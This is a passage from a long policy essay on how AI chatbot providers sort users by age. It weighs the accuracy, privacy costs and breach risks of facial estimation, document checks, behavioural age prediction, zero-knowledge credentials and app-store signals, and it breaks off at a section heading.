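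The same announcement said ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, such as which weapons the killers used and how they got them, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. A historian therefore gets the same answer as a teenager who admires the killers. OpenAI has accepted this drawback, presumably because it doesn't trust itself to tell the two apart.

### A nurse and a patient ask the same question

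Suppose a nurse and a suicidal person each ask how much insulin would kill an adult. If neither adds anything, a chatbot can't tell from their words who needs help. The suicidal person can claim to be a nurse. The chatbot can look for other signs, such as hopelessness earlier in the conversation, but many people in danger hide them, and a nurse who isn't suicidal may sound hopeless after a bad day.

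Even a good detector would make many mistakes because most users aren't in crisis. OpenAI reported that 1,500 in every million users discuss suicide in a given week. Among a million users, a hypothetical detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

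A company can accept more false alarms when its response to them is mild. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it is justified if it reaches one who does. Pausing those seven people's accounts or sending the police to them is harder to justify. FIRE describes a New York bill that would shut some companion chatbots down for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm. That could leave a lonely user with no one to talk to when they most need it.

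Detection also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, yet the spiral continued. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. A system that fails in such obvious cases will not do well with a user who says nothing alarming and slowly stops seeing friends.

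### The privacy cost of close reading

Limits based on conversation spare users a document check, but the company has to examine what they say. Software does most of this, though people also read some chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. One former reader felt that she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI also has people read chats to improve its models, and some of those chats contain sensitive personal information, according to Cox (2026) in *Inside 'Project Lily'*.

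Referrals to law enforcement can have the same chilling effect that EFF fears from identity checks. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but doesn't break the number down. Some may well have prevented a killing. But a man who is frightened by his own violent thoughts and wants to talk them through now has a reason to keep quiet, even if nobody has checked his identity.

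Harms that develop slowly make the problem worse, because to notice them a company has to connect many conversations with one account. Brooks's delusions, for example, grew over weeks. Connecting conversations this way creates a record that privacy groups want to avoid. EFF criticises the CHATBOT Act because it would make companies offer parents a full record of a teenager's chats. Ambrose, who favours parental controls, also warns that such logs could endanger teenagers whose parents do not have their interests at heart. A company could expose less by storing a short-lived warning instead of the text, but a user would find it harder to challenge a warning that was wrong.

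### How supporters of sorting reply

People confide in chatbots partly because the conversations aren't public, and age checks may make them less willing to confide. Some supporters of age checks deny that chatbot users have much claim to anonymity. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that the law may require accounts and age checks because chatbots are services that respond to individuals, not "modern public squares." Whatever its merits in court, this argument doesn't address the practical concern that people will confide less.

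A better reply is that conversation-based limits rely on the companies that have already failed to protect users. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* says companies have not built proper guardrails, so the government must step in. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a service asks for proof of age, but needs tests and access to data to judge a crisis detector. Tech Policy Press suggests requiring companies to test their models and publish the results, but admits that such rules are still vague and may be hard to enforce. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, but a company's report on itself is a weak substitute for an outside test.

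Supporters of age sorting can also point out that a conversation shows signs of danger only after it has begun, while a company that knows a user is 14 can be careful from the first message. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is working to apply its stricter limits on weapons information to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent.

Sorting can help the nurse. A hospital that runs the chatbot under its own contract can let her ask her question without getting a warning or a helpline number. Her messages alone couldn't confirm her job, but her employer can vouch for her. She gets this benefit only at work, though, and at home she is treated like any other user who asks about insulin.

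## How accurately a service can tell a user's age

A company usually has to guess a user's age from the birth date the user typed and perhaps a document, a photograph or a record of past conversations, any of which can be misleading. How often it guesses wrong depends on how old its users are. Almost any method can tell a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old without a document. A claim that a check is "97 per cent accurate" therefore means little without the ages of the people it was tested on.

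Most of the public evidence comes from two testing programmes. NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs developers' age estimation software on millions of official photographs. The other programme is the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government paid for. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, ran the trial and published the results in August 2025. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* counts more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and calls them effective. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* is far more critical. The digital rights group's chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board that month, and the group had complained that the evidence contradicted some of the trial's preliminary claims. The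 tables in the final report partly support both sides.

### A document and a matching selfie

In a document check, the service first finds the user's date of birth in a reliable source, such as a passport. It then confirms that the date belongs to the person at the screen, usually by comparing a live selfie with the document's photograph. Finally, it tells the website or app whether that person is old enough.

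The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C Age Verification* (2025) describes a test in which 328 people posed as ordinary customers. Some presented their real documents and others tried to get past the check. The systems let in 2.95 per cent of those who were too young and refused 3.07 per cent of those who were old enough.

These figures may overstate the industry's accuracy. The trial's detailed chapter presents them as results for the whole trial, but the trial's summary attributes them to the "best-performing systems". At least one vendor, Verifymy, did much worse with adults. At the 18 threshold, it refused up to half of the 18- and 19-year-olds and 17 per cent of people aged 25 and over, who would then have needed another kind of check.

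Wrongful refusals were usually caused by problems such as bad lighting or an unclear picture of the document. The systems were generally good at spotting forgeries, including ones made with AI. Their main weakness was detecting people who used someone else's genuine document, because several vendors could not check a government database for passports reported lost or stolen. Without that check, the only protection is the selfie comparison, which is least reliable when the user is a sibling who looks like the owner.

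Document checks also work better for higher age thresholds than for lower ones. Many 18-year-olds have a driving licence, but the Age Check Certification Scheme notes that the younger the user, the less likely any accessible record shows their age. A service can't rely on documents to tell 13-year-olds from 12-year-olds unless governments allow checks against school, health or similar records.

### Estimating age from a face

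Facial age estimation needs only a selfie and does not require identifying the user. Software trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The service compares the estimate with a threshold and should then delete the picture.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true age, in either direction. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results from NIST, which updates them as developers submit new software. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in US immigration offices, the mean absolute error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

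Photo quality also affects accuracy. One algorithm from Yoti, a British age-check company, was off by an average of 3.3 years on the immigration office photos, which are well lit and have a plain background. It was off by 4.3 years on webcam photos taken by border officers, which are often poorly lit and taken at an angle. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom is probably more like the border photos. But a selfie app can ask the user to try again, which NIST's tests don't allow for because they use stored photos. The tests also leave out disguises and make-up.

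### Why services set the threshold above 18

When age estimates are off by two or three years, a service that admits everyone estimated to be 18 or older will admit many 17-year-olds. Many services therefore use a buffer age. They set the threshold several years above the legal age and send anyone whose estimated age is below it to a second check, such as a document check.

Suppose a hypothetical system's estimates follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of 3 years, so that about two-thirds of them fall within 3 years of the truth. With a threshold of 18, a 17-year-old passes if the estimate is at least one year too high, which happens about 37 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 25 means the estimate has to be at least eight years too high, and only about 0.4 per cent of 17-year-olds pass. However, about 84 per cent of 22-year-olds would then be estimated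 as under 25 and need the second check, compared with about 5 per cent of 30-year-olds.

Real systems are worse than the invented one at keeping 17-year-olds out. The best algorithms in NIST's tests match or beat the example's mean error of about 2.4 years. Yet at a threshold of 25, even the best of the 33 algorithms passed 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds, nearly five times the share in the example. The median algorithm passed 7.8 per cent and the worst 52 per cent. Large overestimates are evidently more common than they would be under a bell curve, at least for some groups of people. For this reason, Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean error is the wrong measure for an age check, although vendors like to quote it.

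Younger teenagers are easier to identify as underage. One algorithm that let through 10 per cent of 17-year-olds at this threshold let through only 2 per cent of 14-year-olds, so a vendor can improve its score by testing on a higher proportion of 14-year-olds.

The table shows the trade-off for two of the better algorithms in the same edition, one from the French company Idemia and one from Yoti. The figures for minors cover 13- to 17-year-olds and give more weight to the older ones, who are more likely to try to get in. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

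| Threshold | Idemia: minors who pass | Idemia: adults who need a second check | Yoti: minors who pass | Yoti: adults who need a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.4% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | under 0.1% | 25.1% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

Ages 18 to 24 make up 13 per cent of the range from 18 to 71, so at a threshold of 25 most adults who need a second check probably are under 25. A chatbot with many users in their early twenties would send a much larger share of its adults to the second check than the table shows.

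A high threshold also can't fully make up for inaccurate software. The worst algorithm still passed 4.3 per cent of minors at a threshold of 31. According to the Australian trial's guidance, wrongful passes for an age limit of 18 "tend to zero" at a threshold of about 21 or 22. That looks optimistic, because the median algorithm in NIST's tests passed 9 per cent of minors at a threshold of 22.

The software has improved since. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that a new algorithm from the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongful passes at a threshold of 25 in NIST's May 2026 results, at 1.7 per cent, plus or minus 1 percentage point.

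### Who gets the wrong result

Error rates vary by sex and region of birth. NIST sorts its photographs by both, using region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Most algorithms let a higher share of 17-year-old girls than boys pass as 25. The Yoti algorithm in the table passed about 11 per cent of girls born in East Africa, 12 per cent of those born in East Asia and 5 per cent of those born in Eastern Europe. For boys from the same three regions, the figures were 1.2, 2.0 and 0.6 per cent.

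The pattern differs between algorithms. One from the Slovak company Innovatrics passed 17 per cent of the East African girls but only 1.4 per cent of the East Asian girls. Another, from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology, passed 76 per cent of East African boys, about twice its rate for girls. A service that picks its software by overall accuracy could therefore give the adult version of a chatbot to a large share of the girls, or boys, in one community.

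Age checks can also turn away adults. In the May 2026 results, an algorithm from the American company Entrust wrongly rejected 12.8 per cent of men but 6.0 per cent of women, and both figures were among the lowest so far. The gap would fit a tendency to guess women's ages higher than men's, which makes both adult women and 17-year-old girls more likely to pass.

The gaps between groups are narrowing in the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update. Developers have also cut errors for particular groups. In February, for example, an algorithm from the American company ROC reached a mean error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest so far (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*).

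The Australian trial grouped people by skin tone instead. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives a mean error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. Darker skin reflects less light, so the camera records less detail, and developers have trained much of the software on too few dark-skinned faces. The Scheme judged the gap acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment law, which tolerates differences of up to 20 per cent between groups. But a mean error doesn't show whether the larger errors let minors in or keep adults out. The trial included too few Indigenous Australians to support a conclusion about them.

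### Age limits of 13 and 16

The trial ran more than 27,000 facial tests, mostly in schools, and published detailed tables for thresholds of 13 and 16 but not for 18. At the threshold of 16, with no buffer, the systems let in 73 per cent of 15-year-olds, 59 per cent of 14-year-olds, 38 per cent of 13-year-olds and 25 per cent of children under 13. These figures come from six vendors, after the trial dropped two others for consistently poor results.

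The systems also refused some people they should have admitted. The table gives refusal rates of 13.9 per cent for 16-year-olds and 8.7 per cent for 17-year-olds, but the text beside it gives 8.5 and 2.6 per cent. With the age threshold set at 13, seven vendors together admitted 63 per cent of 12-year-olds and refused 24 per cent of 13-year-olds.

The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age without a buffer. That is fair, but a buffer is much harder to use at 16 than at 18. If a service for people aged 16 and over accepts only age estimates of 19 or above, it has to send most 16- and 17-year-olds to a second check, and they are less likely than adults to have an identity document. The trial can therefore support both the Australian Government's claim that age estimation can work for adult content and the complaint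 that the trial's confident summary is poorly supported by its own figures for teenagers.

### How OpenAI predicts age

ChatGPT makes its first guess at a user's age without a photograph. OpenAI says its software looks at topics, times of day and how long the account has existed. Users who give an age of 13 to 17 get the teen version by default (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*), so the prediction matters mainly for those who claim to be adults.

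Such signals can mislead. A service might mistake a maths teacher who asks about quadratic equations every afternoon at four for a pupil, or a 16-year-old who writes code late at night for a professional.

The prediction can change as an account's history grows, so OpenAI may move an adult to the teen version after a year of using ChatGPT. The account keeps working, and the user gets an email and a prompt to prove their age through Persona, which in Italy may ask for both a selfie and a document. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who don't want software to study their habits can opt out by taking the check in advance, if OpenAI offers it for their account. In late 2026 OpenAI did not offer this option to everyone, and a fault in the mobile app showed it even to people who could not use it.

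OpenAI has promised to treat users as under 18 when it is uncertain of their age. How cautious this is depends on how much doubt OpenAI will accept before treating someone as an adult. In its current explanation, OpenAI gives neither that threshold nor an error rate, and admits only that age prediction "is not perfect".

The appeal can also get a user's age wrong. A 17-year-old whom the software has correctly identified as a minor can send Persona a selfie, and whether they pass as an adult depends on the threshold. In the invented example above, more than a third of 17-year-olds would pass if the threshold were 18, but hardly any would if it were 25. Persona lets each client choose its thresholds, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme. OpenAI doesn't state which age it chose.

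### What the reported error rate means at ChatGPT's scale

The only public figures on the accuracy of OpenAI's age prediction come from March 2026 press reports about its internal tests. The Decoder reports that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases. The Next Web reports that it could put about 10 per cent of users in the wrong category.

These may be two versions of the same number, but the 12 per cent is a share of minors. An error rate of 10 per cent among all users could consist mostly of adults whom the software took for minors, so the 12 per cent is more useful for judging whether the system protects children. That figure may be out of date, since OpenAI had five more months to improve the software before it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August.

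The Decoder also reports that 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the system mistakes 12 per cent of them for adults, 12 million minors get the adult version. The real number could be lower, because teenagers who give their true age get the teen version by default. It could also be higher, because the minors who lie about their age may be the ones who behave most like adults.

The reports give no error rate for adults. If ChatGPT had 1.1 billion adult users a week and misclassified 5 per cent of them as minors, a rate invented for this example, 55 million adults would be in the teen version alongside the 88 million minors. Adults would then make up nearly four in ten of the teen version's users. The software would misclassify more than four times as many adults as minors, because ChatGPT has far more adult users.

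Catching more of the remaining 12 million minors would therefore mean misflagging more adults. If OpenAI set the software to flag more users as minors, halving the number it missed but raising the share of misflagged adults from 5 to 8 per cent, it would find 6 million more minors and misflag another 33 million adults. Whether that is worth it depends on what the teen version removes. Few adults would miss anatomically detailed descriptions of stabbings, but many would object to losing the whole service.

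The appeal would probably let through few additional minors. If a tenth of the 88 million minors the software caught tried a selfie and 2 per cent of those passed, 176,000 would return to the adult version, compared with the 12 million the software never caught. The 2 per cent figure assumes a high age threshold and good software. At a threshold of 18, the number of minors who pass could be many times larger.

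### Inferring age from what users say

Conversations sometimes contain much better evidence of age than topics and times of day, such as a mention of being in Year 9 or turning 15 next week. But these mentions are easy to misread. The person in Year 9 may be the user's daughter, a character in the user's novel, or a pupil whose essay a teacher has pasted in. A model can often work out who is meant if it sees the whole conversation rather than a single message.

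Writing style is weak evidence of a user's age. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* (2025) lists vocabulary and slang typical of preteens as a possible sign that a user is under 12, but rates it as low confidence. It gives higher ratings to facts such as a place on the electoral roll, which in Australia suggests that someone is at least 18. A credit card does not prove that a user is 18, because Australians can hold one as an additional cardholder from 16.

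The trial reviewed documents and interviewed the nine vendors, but it recorded accuracy "as claimed" and did not measure it. Its main conclusion is still plausible. These methods can often separate adults from children, but they are poor at telling teenagers' ages apart, because a teenager has few bank records, purchases or other traces that differ from one year to the next. For example, one vendor that looked at email addresses found that a school address was a good sign of a school-age user. Its results for people aged 16 to 19 clustered around the threshold of 18, and its clients usually discarded them and asked for a selfie.

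The consequences of a guess about a user's age matter as much as its accuracy. For example, Anthropic allows only adults to use its own Claude apps, and it disables accounts that appear to belong to minors instead of moving them to a teen version. An adult mistaken for a minor could therefore lose the account and everything in it.

Anthropic therefore has good reason to want stronger evidence before it acts. A remark about Year 9 might justify toning down an answer, but it is a poor basis for closing an account unless other messages support it. OpenAI can act on a weaker suspicion because its mistakes do less harm to the user. But a company that waits for more evidence misses more minors, and any minor Anthropic misses gets a service meant for adults. An adults-only rule enforced by guessing, though it looks stricter than a teen version, may leave more of the minors who use the service without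 any protection made for them.

### Which check suits which limit

Age prediction suits limits that an adult can tolerate for a few days, such as toned-down gore or a chatbot that refuses to flirt. It covers every account and requires nothing from most users. An error rate of 12 per cent is tolerable here only because a missed minor gets a somewhat too frank answer, and because without prediction the company would miss every minor who lied about their birth date. Age prediction also needs a quick appeal that works for every adult wrongly flagged as a minor, which OpenAI does not clearly offer.

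Erotica needs a stricter check, because more teenagers would try to get past it. A system that missed 12 per cent of minors would admit 120,000 of every million who tried. A document check with the error rate from the Australian trial would admit about 30,000. Good face estimation with a threshold of 25 may admit no more than that, although the tests are too different for an exact comparison. The sensible order is to offer face estimation first and ask for a document only from people who look younger than 25, so that most adults over 30 would never have to show one.

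An age limit of 13 or 16 is the hardest to enforce, because estimating age from a face is unreliable around those ages and many of the users have no identity document. The child flag that Ambrose proposes may work better for these limits, since a parent knows the child's age. An age check is not enough for content about self-harm, because adults are at risk too, and it does not help with content about poisons or cyberattacks.

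## What an age check reveals, and how far cryptography can limit it

Checking a document is more accurate than guessing age from behaviour, but it requires the user to send a picture of a passport or driving licence to a company they may never have heard of. The AI company needs to know only whether the user is over 18, but the document also shows a name, a face, an identity number and often a home address. The risk depends largely on who receives the picture and how long they keep it.

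### What Persona collects for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI sends ChatGPT users to Persona to check their age, while Anthropic sends Claude users there to verify who holds the account. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that Anthropic began these checks in April 2026 with a small number of accounts whose activity suggested fraud or abuse. The table compares the terms on OpenAI's help page about age prediction with those in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, as of late 2026.

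| | OpenAI's age check | Anthropic's identity check |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country | A physical identity document and possibly a live selfie |
| What the AI company gets | A date of birth or an age estimate | Access to the records on Persona's platform |
| Who can see the images | Persona, but not OpenAI | Persona, and Anthropic when it needs to, for example to review an appeal |
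| When Persona deletes them | Within seven days | No published period |

Persona can give OpenAI a user's full date of birth rather than only a yes or no. OpenAI can use the date to move a 16-year-old's account out of the teen version on the right day, but doesn't need it for a 40-year-old. Users may cover the identity number on their document before uploading it, but their name must stay visible.

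The seven days are a maximum. In February 2026 Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told a security researcher that Persona schedules data from age checks for deletion as soon as the check is complete. He said Persona keeps OpenAI's data in general for at most one year, a limit that presumably covers identity checks on developers, and any client's data for at most three years. Celeste (2026) published his emails in full in *the watchers, pt. 2* and warned that outsiders could not verify most of what he said.

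These limits determine how many documents a thief could steal at once. If, hypothetically, 100,000 people uploaded a document each day, Persona would hold up to 700,000 documents under a seven-day limit and 36.5 million under a one-year limit.

Anthropic calls itself the data controller, which means it decides how Persona uses the data and for how long Persona keeps it. An earlier version of Anthropic's page said Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set. The current version drops that sentence, and Anthropic's spokesperson did not give a deletion date when asked, according to The State of AI. CyberInsider reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect ID numbers, photographs or videos of the user, and facial geometry templates (measurements that software uses to recognise a face). Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems or train its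 models on them.

Anthropic has a better reason than OpenAI to keep a record of users, because it needs one to recognize banned users who return. That might justify a long retention period, but it doesn't justify leaving the period unpublished. Anthropic may also check users' ages, though reports differ on which company does the checks. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* names Persona, while SQ Magazine names Yoti.

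Some ChatGPT users in Italy have to go through checks by two outside companies. Users there must verify their age, and OpenAI may deactivate the account of anyone who misses the deadline. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that a user can recover a deactivated account through a check by Stripe, a payments company. But Stripe's check does not change the account's age category, so an adult in the teen version must also go through Persona to leave it.

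Persona also screens OpenAI's users against public sanctions lists by name, birth date and country. Celeste found public records of this service going back to November 2023. Song said the service stores nothing and uses no facial data. He also said that more than 99 per cent of matches in Persona's watchlist checks are false, and attributed this to how few details the software compares. Collecting less data limits the harm from a breach, but here it also causes the software to mistake more innocent people for someone on a list.

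Age prediction spares most ChatGPT users a document check. It analyses conversations and times of use that OpenAI already holds, so it adds only a guess about the user's age to OpenAI's records. A thief could do less with that guess than with a driving licence. However, prediction is harder to notice or refuse than a document check. Users can email OpenAI to object, but OpenAI promises a way out only through the Persona check, which requires a selfie or a document.

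### What has gone wrong

On 3 October 2025, Discord disclosed the theft of about 70,000 users' identity documents. According to Frigo (2026), in *KYC & Identity Verification Breach Tracker*, the attackers tricked a support agent at an outside customer-service company rather than breaking into the system that checked ages. Discord named the company as 5CA, which denies that its systems were involved and says that it did not handle identity documents for Discord. The victims had challenged an age decision, so many of them were probably adults whom the first check had wrongly judged to be underage.

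People need a way to appeal any check that makes mistakes, and whoever reviews the appeal usually needs to see the evidence. That access is a weak point in Anthropic's arrangement, which lets its staff open records on Persona's platform. OpenAI's arrangement keeps the images from its own staff but still depends on Persona's staff and systems.

Discord tested Persona in Britain in January 2026 and decided not to use it. Discord said that facial age estimation must run entirely on the user's phone, so that the picture never leaves it, and that "Persona did not meet that bar," according to Biometric Update. Song disputes part of this, saying Persona had offered Discord on-device checks. Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* now carries a note that, under a newer approach, most users will not have to confirm their age group. Running the software on the phone avoids collecting face images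 on a server, but the site then has to trust a result from a device that the user controls and might tamper with.

People often link Discord's decision to the exposure of Persona's code. On 16 February, Celeste and two colleagues revealed that nearly 2,500 files of it were readable on a server meant for government work. Fortune (2026) reports that the code described 269 kinds of check, including facial recognition against watchlists. In Persona's *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026) replied that a visitor's browser already downloads the same code in a less readable form and that the files contained no customer data. Song added that each client chooses which checks to run. The files showed what Persona's software can do, but nobody has shown that a customer's document leaked.

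The breach at IDScan, an American company, was far worse. Bars, car rental firms and cannabis shops use its scanners to check customers' identity and age. In late August 2026 a criminal service began selling what it said were scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The seller offered a journalist's own licence as a free sample. In *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*, Krebs (2026) compared the time stamps on friends' and relatives' scans with where they had been that day. This led him to car rental desks, a cannabis shop and finally IDScan.

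IDScan confirmed the breach on 4 September in a notice set up so that search engines would not list it (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). It later estimated that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people and said that the hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026 (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Krebs's scan dated from June 2025, so either IDScan still had it when that access began about ten months later, or the hackers got in much earlier than the company believes.

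Most of these scans came from shops and counters rather than websites, but storing scans creates the same risk online. IDScan uploaded the scans and stored them to help verify later ones, which left copies that could be stolen, whereas a doorman who looks at a licence and hands it back keeps no copy.

Other firms that check people online have had smaller breaches. A breach at Veriff exposed the details of more than 8,000 customers of a mobile phone company, according to teiss' *Data Security Incident at Veriff Impacted Total Wireless Customers, MVNO Says*. At Sumsub, an intrusion in July 2024 went unnoticed until January 2026, though the company says the intruder reached only names and some contact details. *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a list of 88 such incidents since 2011, 41 of which leaked documents, selfies or biometric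 data. A company that sells privacy software compiled the list, and nobody can calculate a risk per check from it without knowing how many checks went safely. The list does show that using a specialist firm doesn't guarantee that people's data will stay safe.

### How a phone can prove "over 18" and nothing else

Deleting pictures quickly reduces the damage from a breach, but cryptography can keep the site and its contractors from ever receiving a picture. The method relies on a digital signature, a string of characters that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. The process has five steps.

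1. An issuer, such as a government agency, confirms the user's identity once. It creates a digital credential containing the birth date and signs it.
2. The phone stores the credential and ties it to a secret key in the phone's secure hardware, so that a copy of the credential is useless on another phone.
3. When the user visits a site with an age limit, the site asks for proof of age and sends a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old proof.
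4. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature, that the birth date is at least 18 years ago, and that its secret key has responded to this random number.
5. The site checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It does not contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which site asked.

A phone could show only the signed words "over 18", as digital driving licences can already do. But the signature is unique, and the phone would show the same one to every site. Two sites that compared records could recognise the same visitor, and an issuer that had kept a copy of the signature could name that visitor. Issuers can supply a batch of credentials and have the phone use each one once. This stops sites from matching visitors, but it doesn't stop an issuer that works with a site from identifying them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone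 proves that it has a valid signature without showing it.

The Schnorr protocol lets a phone prove that it holds a secret number without revealing it. In this small example, powers and their products are replaced by their remainders after division by 23. The phone's secret is 7, and the site has the public value 2⁷, which leaves 13. The phone picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴, which leaves 16. The site replies with a random challenge, 3. The phone calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the phone sends the remainder of 25 after division by 11, which is 3. The site then checks that 2³ matches 16 × 13³. Both leave 8, so the phone passes.

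The site has seen 16 and 3, but the random 4 hides the secret. A phone that didn't know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which would work one time in 11. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to guess the challenge or find the secret by trial and error. An age proof applies the same idea to a longer claim. Software turns the signature check and the date comparison into a long series of arithmetic steps, and the phone proves that it knows inputs that satisfy every step.

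The proof limits only what the age check reveals. The site still sees the user's internet address and usually learns which issuer signed the credential, which may reveal the user's country. If a ChatGPT subscriber pays by card, OpenAI already has their name and conversations, so the benefit for them is that Persona never receives their licence. Someone who uses a spare email address gains more, because without the proof, the age check would be the only thing connecting the account to their name.

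### What people can use now

The European Union has built an age verification app that works this way. Kolas (2026) explains in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that a user sets it up with a government identity document or something similar, and platforms then see only a cryptographic proof of age. The EU presented the app as technically ready in April 2026. Within days, Biometric Update reported that a new version was due after claims of a biometrics bypass and of exposure. Neither claim concerns the mathematics of the proof, but even a sound proof does little to establish a user's age if a teenager can get past the lock on a parent's app and request one.

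The EU's digital identity wallet can hold driving licences, diplomas and other documents, and users can choose to prove their name as well as their age. Each member state must offer a wallet by the end of 2026. The age app follows the same technical standards, so countries can build it into their wallets.

Google announced in 2025 that its Wallet app would support zero-knowledge proofs of age, and that July it published the underlying code for others to use. The code works with the kind of signature that digital driving licences already carry, so issuers do not need to replace those licences. A user still needs a digital identity document that Google Wallet accepts and a site that accepts the proof.

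Few people can yet use cryptographic proof of age with a chatbot. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in Washington, found that many of the most private designs are not widely available. OpenAI's help page lists a selfie or an uploaded document as ways to verify age and does not mention cryptographic proof. Anthropic's identity check requires physical ID and does not accept digital versions, including mobile driving licences. AI companies could start accepting cryptographic proof, at least where suitable credentials exist.

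### Age signals from phones and app stores

A simpler remedy, already in use, is for an app to ask the phone's operating system or app store for the user's age bracket, such as 13 to 15 or 18 and over, and adjust its limits. Apple and Google often know an account owner's rough age from the user, a parent or an earlier check. The app receives no document or exact birth date. California has passed a law requiring operating systems to send such signals.

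Claude's mobile app uses these signals to keep minors out. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that if the App Store or Play Store reports a user as under 18, the user can't create an account or sign in. Anthropic is introducing this restriction in stages across American states whose laws require app stores to verify ages and share the result. Anthropic can't correct a wrong age, so the user has to ask Apple or Google. If a parent set the age when creating a family account, the user may need that parent's help, even as an adult.

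An app-store signal is a statement from Apple or Google rather than a zero-knowledge proof, and the app has to trust it. The signal reveals little to the app, but it gives two large companies a role in deciding who may use thousands of other companies' apps. It is only as accurate as the age on the account. If a 12-year-old typed a false birth year when setting up the phone and nobody checked it, every app gets the same false answer. Someone who opens a chatbot in a laptop's browser doesn't go through an app store, so the chatbot gets no signal.

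### What cryptography can't solve

A proof of age shows that a phone holds an adult's credential, but someone else may be using the phone. A fingerprint or face lock helps unless a parent unlocks the phone and hands it to a child. An adult could also set up a service that uses one credential to answer age checks for thousands of teenagers. If the proofs can't be linked to each other, the site can't detect that they all came from the same credential.

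A site can cap the number of accounts per credential if the phone produces a code that stays the same each time the credential is used there but differs on every other site. However, the code also lets the site link two accounts held by the same person. A woman who keeps a separate account for questions about an abusive husband would lose that separation.

Many people have no suitable credential or no phone that can store one. KGI concludes that no age signal is good enough alone, so a service should accept several and let users choose a more private one if they have it. This is sensible for adults, but it also lets minors pick the weakest check, as when a 17-year-old tries a selfie instead of a signed credential.

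Everyone also has to trust the issuer. Anyone who steals its signing key can forge credentials that say the holder is an adult. When a phone is lost, someone has to cancel its credentials. If a site asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid, the issuer may learn which site the user is visiting. Credentials that expire after a few weeks avoid the need for this check, but the phone has to keep renewing them.

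Kolas objects that even zero-knowledge systems require an identity check at the start, which leaves data for hackers to target. One issuer, France's agency for identity documents, confirmed a breach in 2026 that affected 11.7 million people, according to Paganini. But a passport agency holds its records whether or not websites check ages, so a credential from that agency need not create a new store of documents. The objection is much stronger if a private company collects new scans to set up the app, because that company could become a target like IDScan.

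Trusted access can't use these anonymous proofs, because OpenAI and Anthropic want to know who is using a permissive model. A signed digital credential could still give them a user's name and professional qualification without a home address or a picture of a passport. Beyond that, the user's privacy depends on how many people can open their records and how soon the company deletes them.

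## Whether a teen version protects minors, and whether they stay in it

Sorting users by age helps minors only if the teen version is safer than the adult one and minors keep using it. The best evidence on safety is for ChatGPT for Teens, because outsiders have tested it at length and OpenAI publishes its own scores. Much less is known about whether minors stay in the teen version, and most of the evidence comes from pornography sites and social media.

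### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

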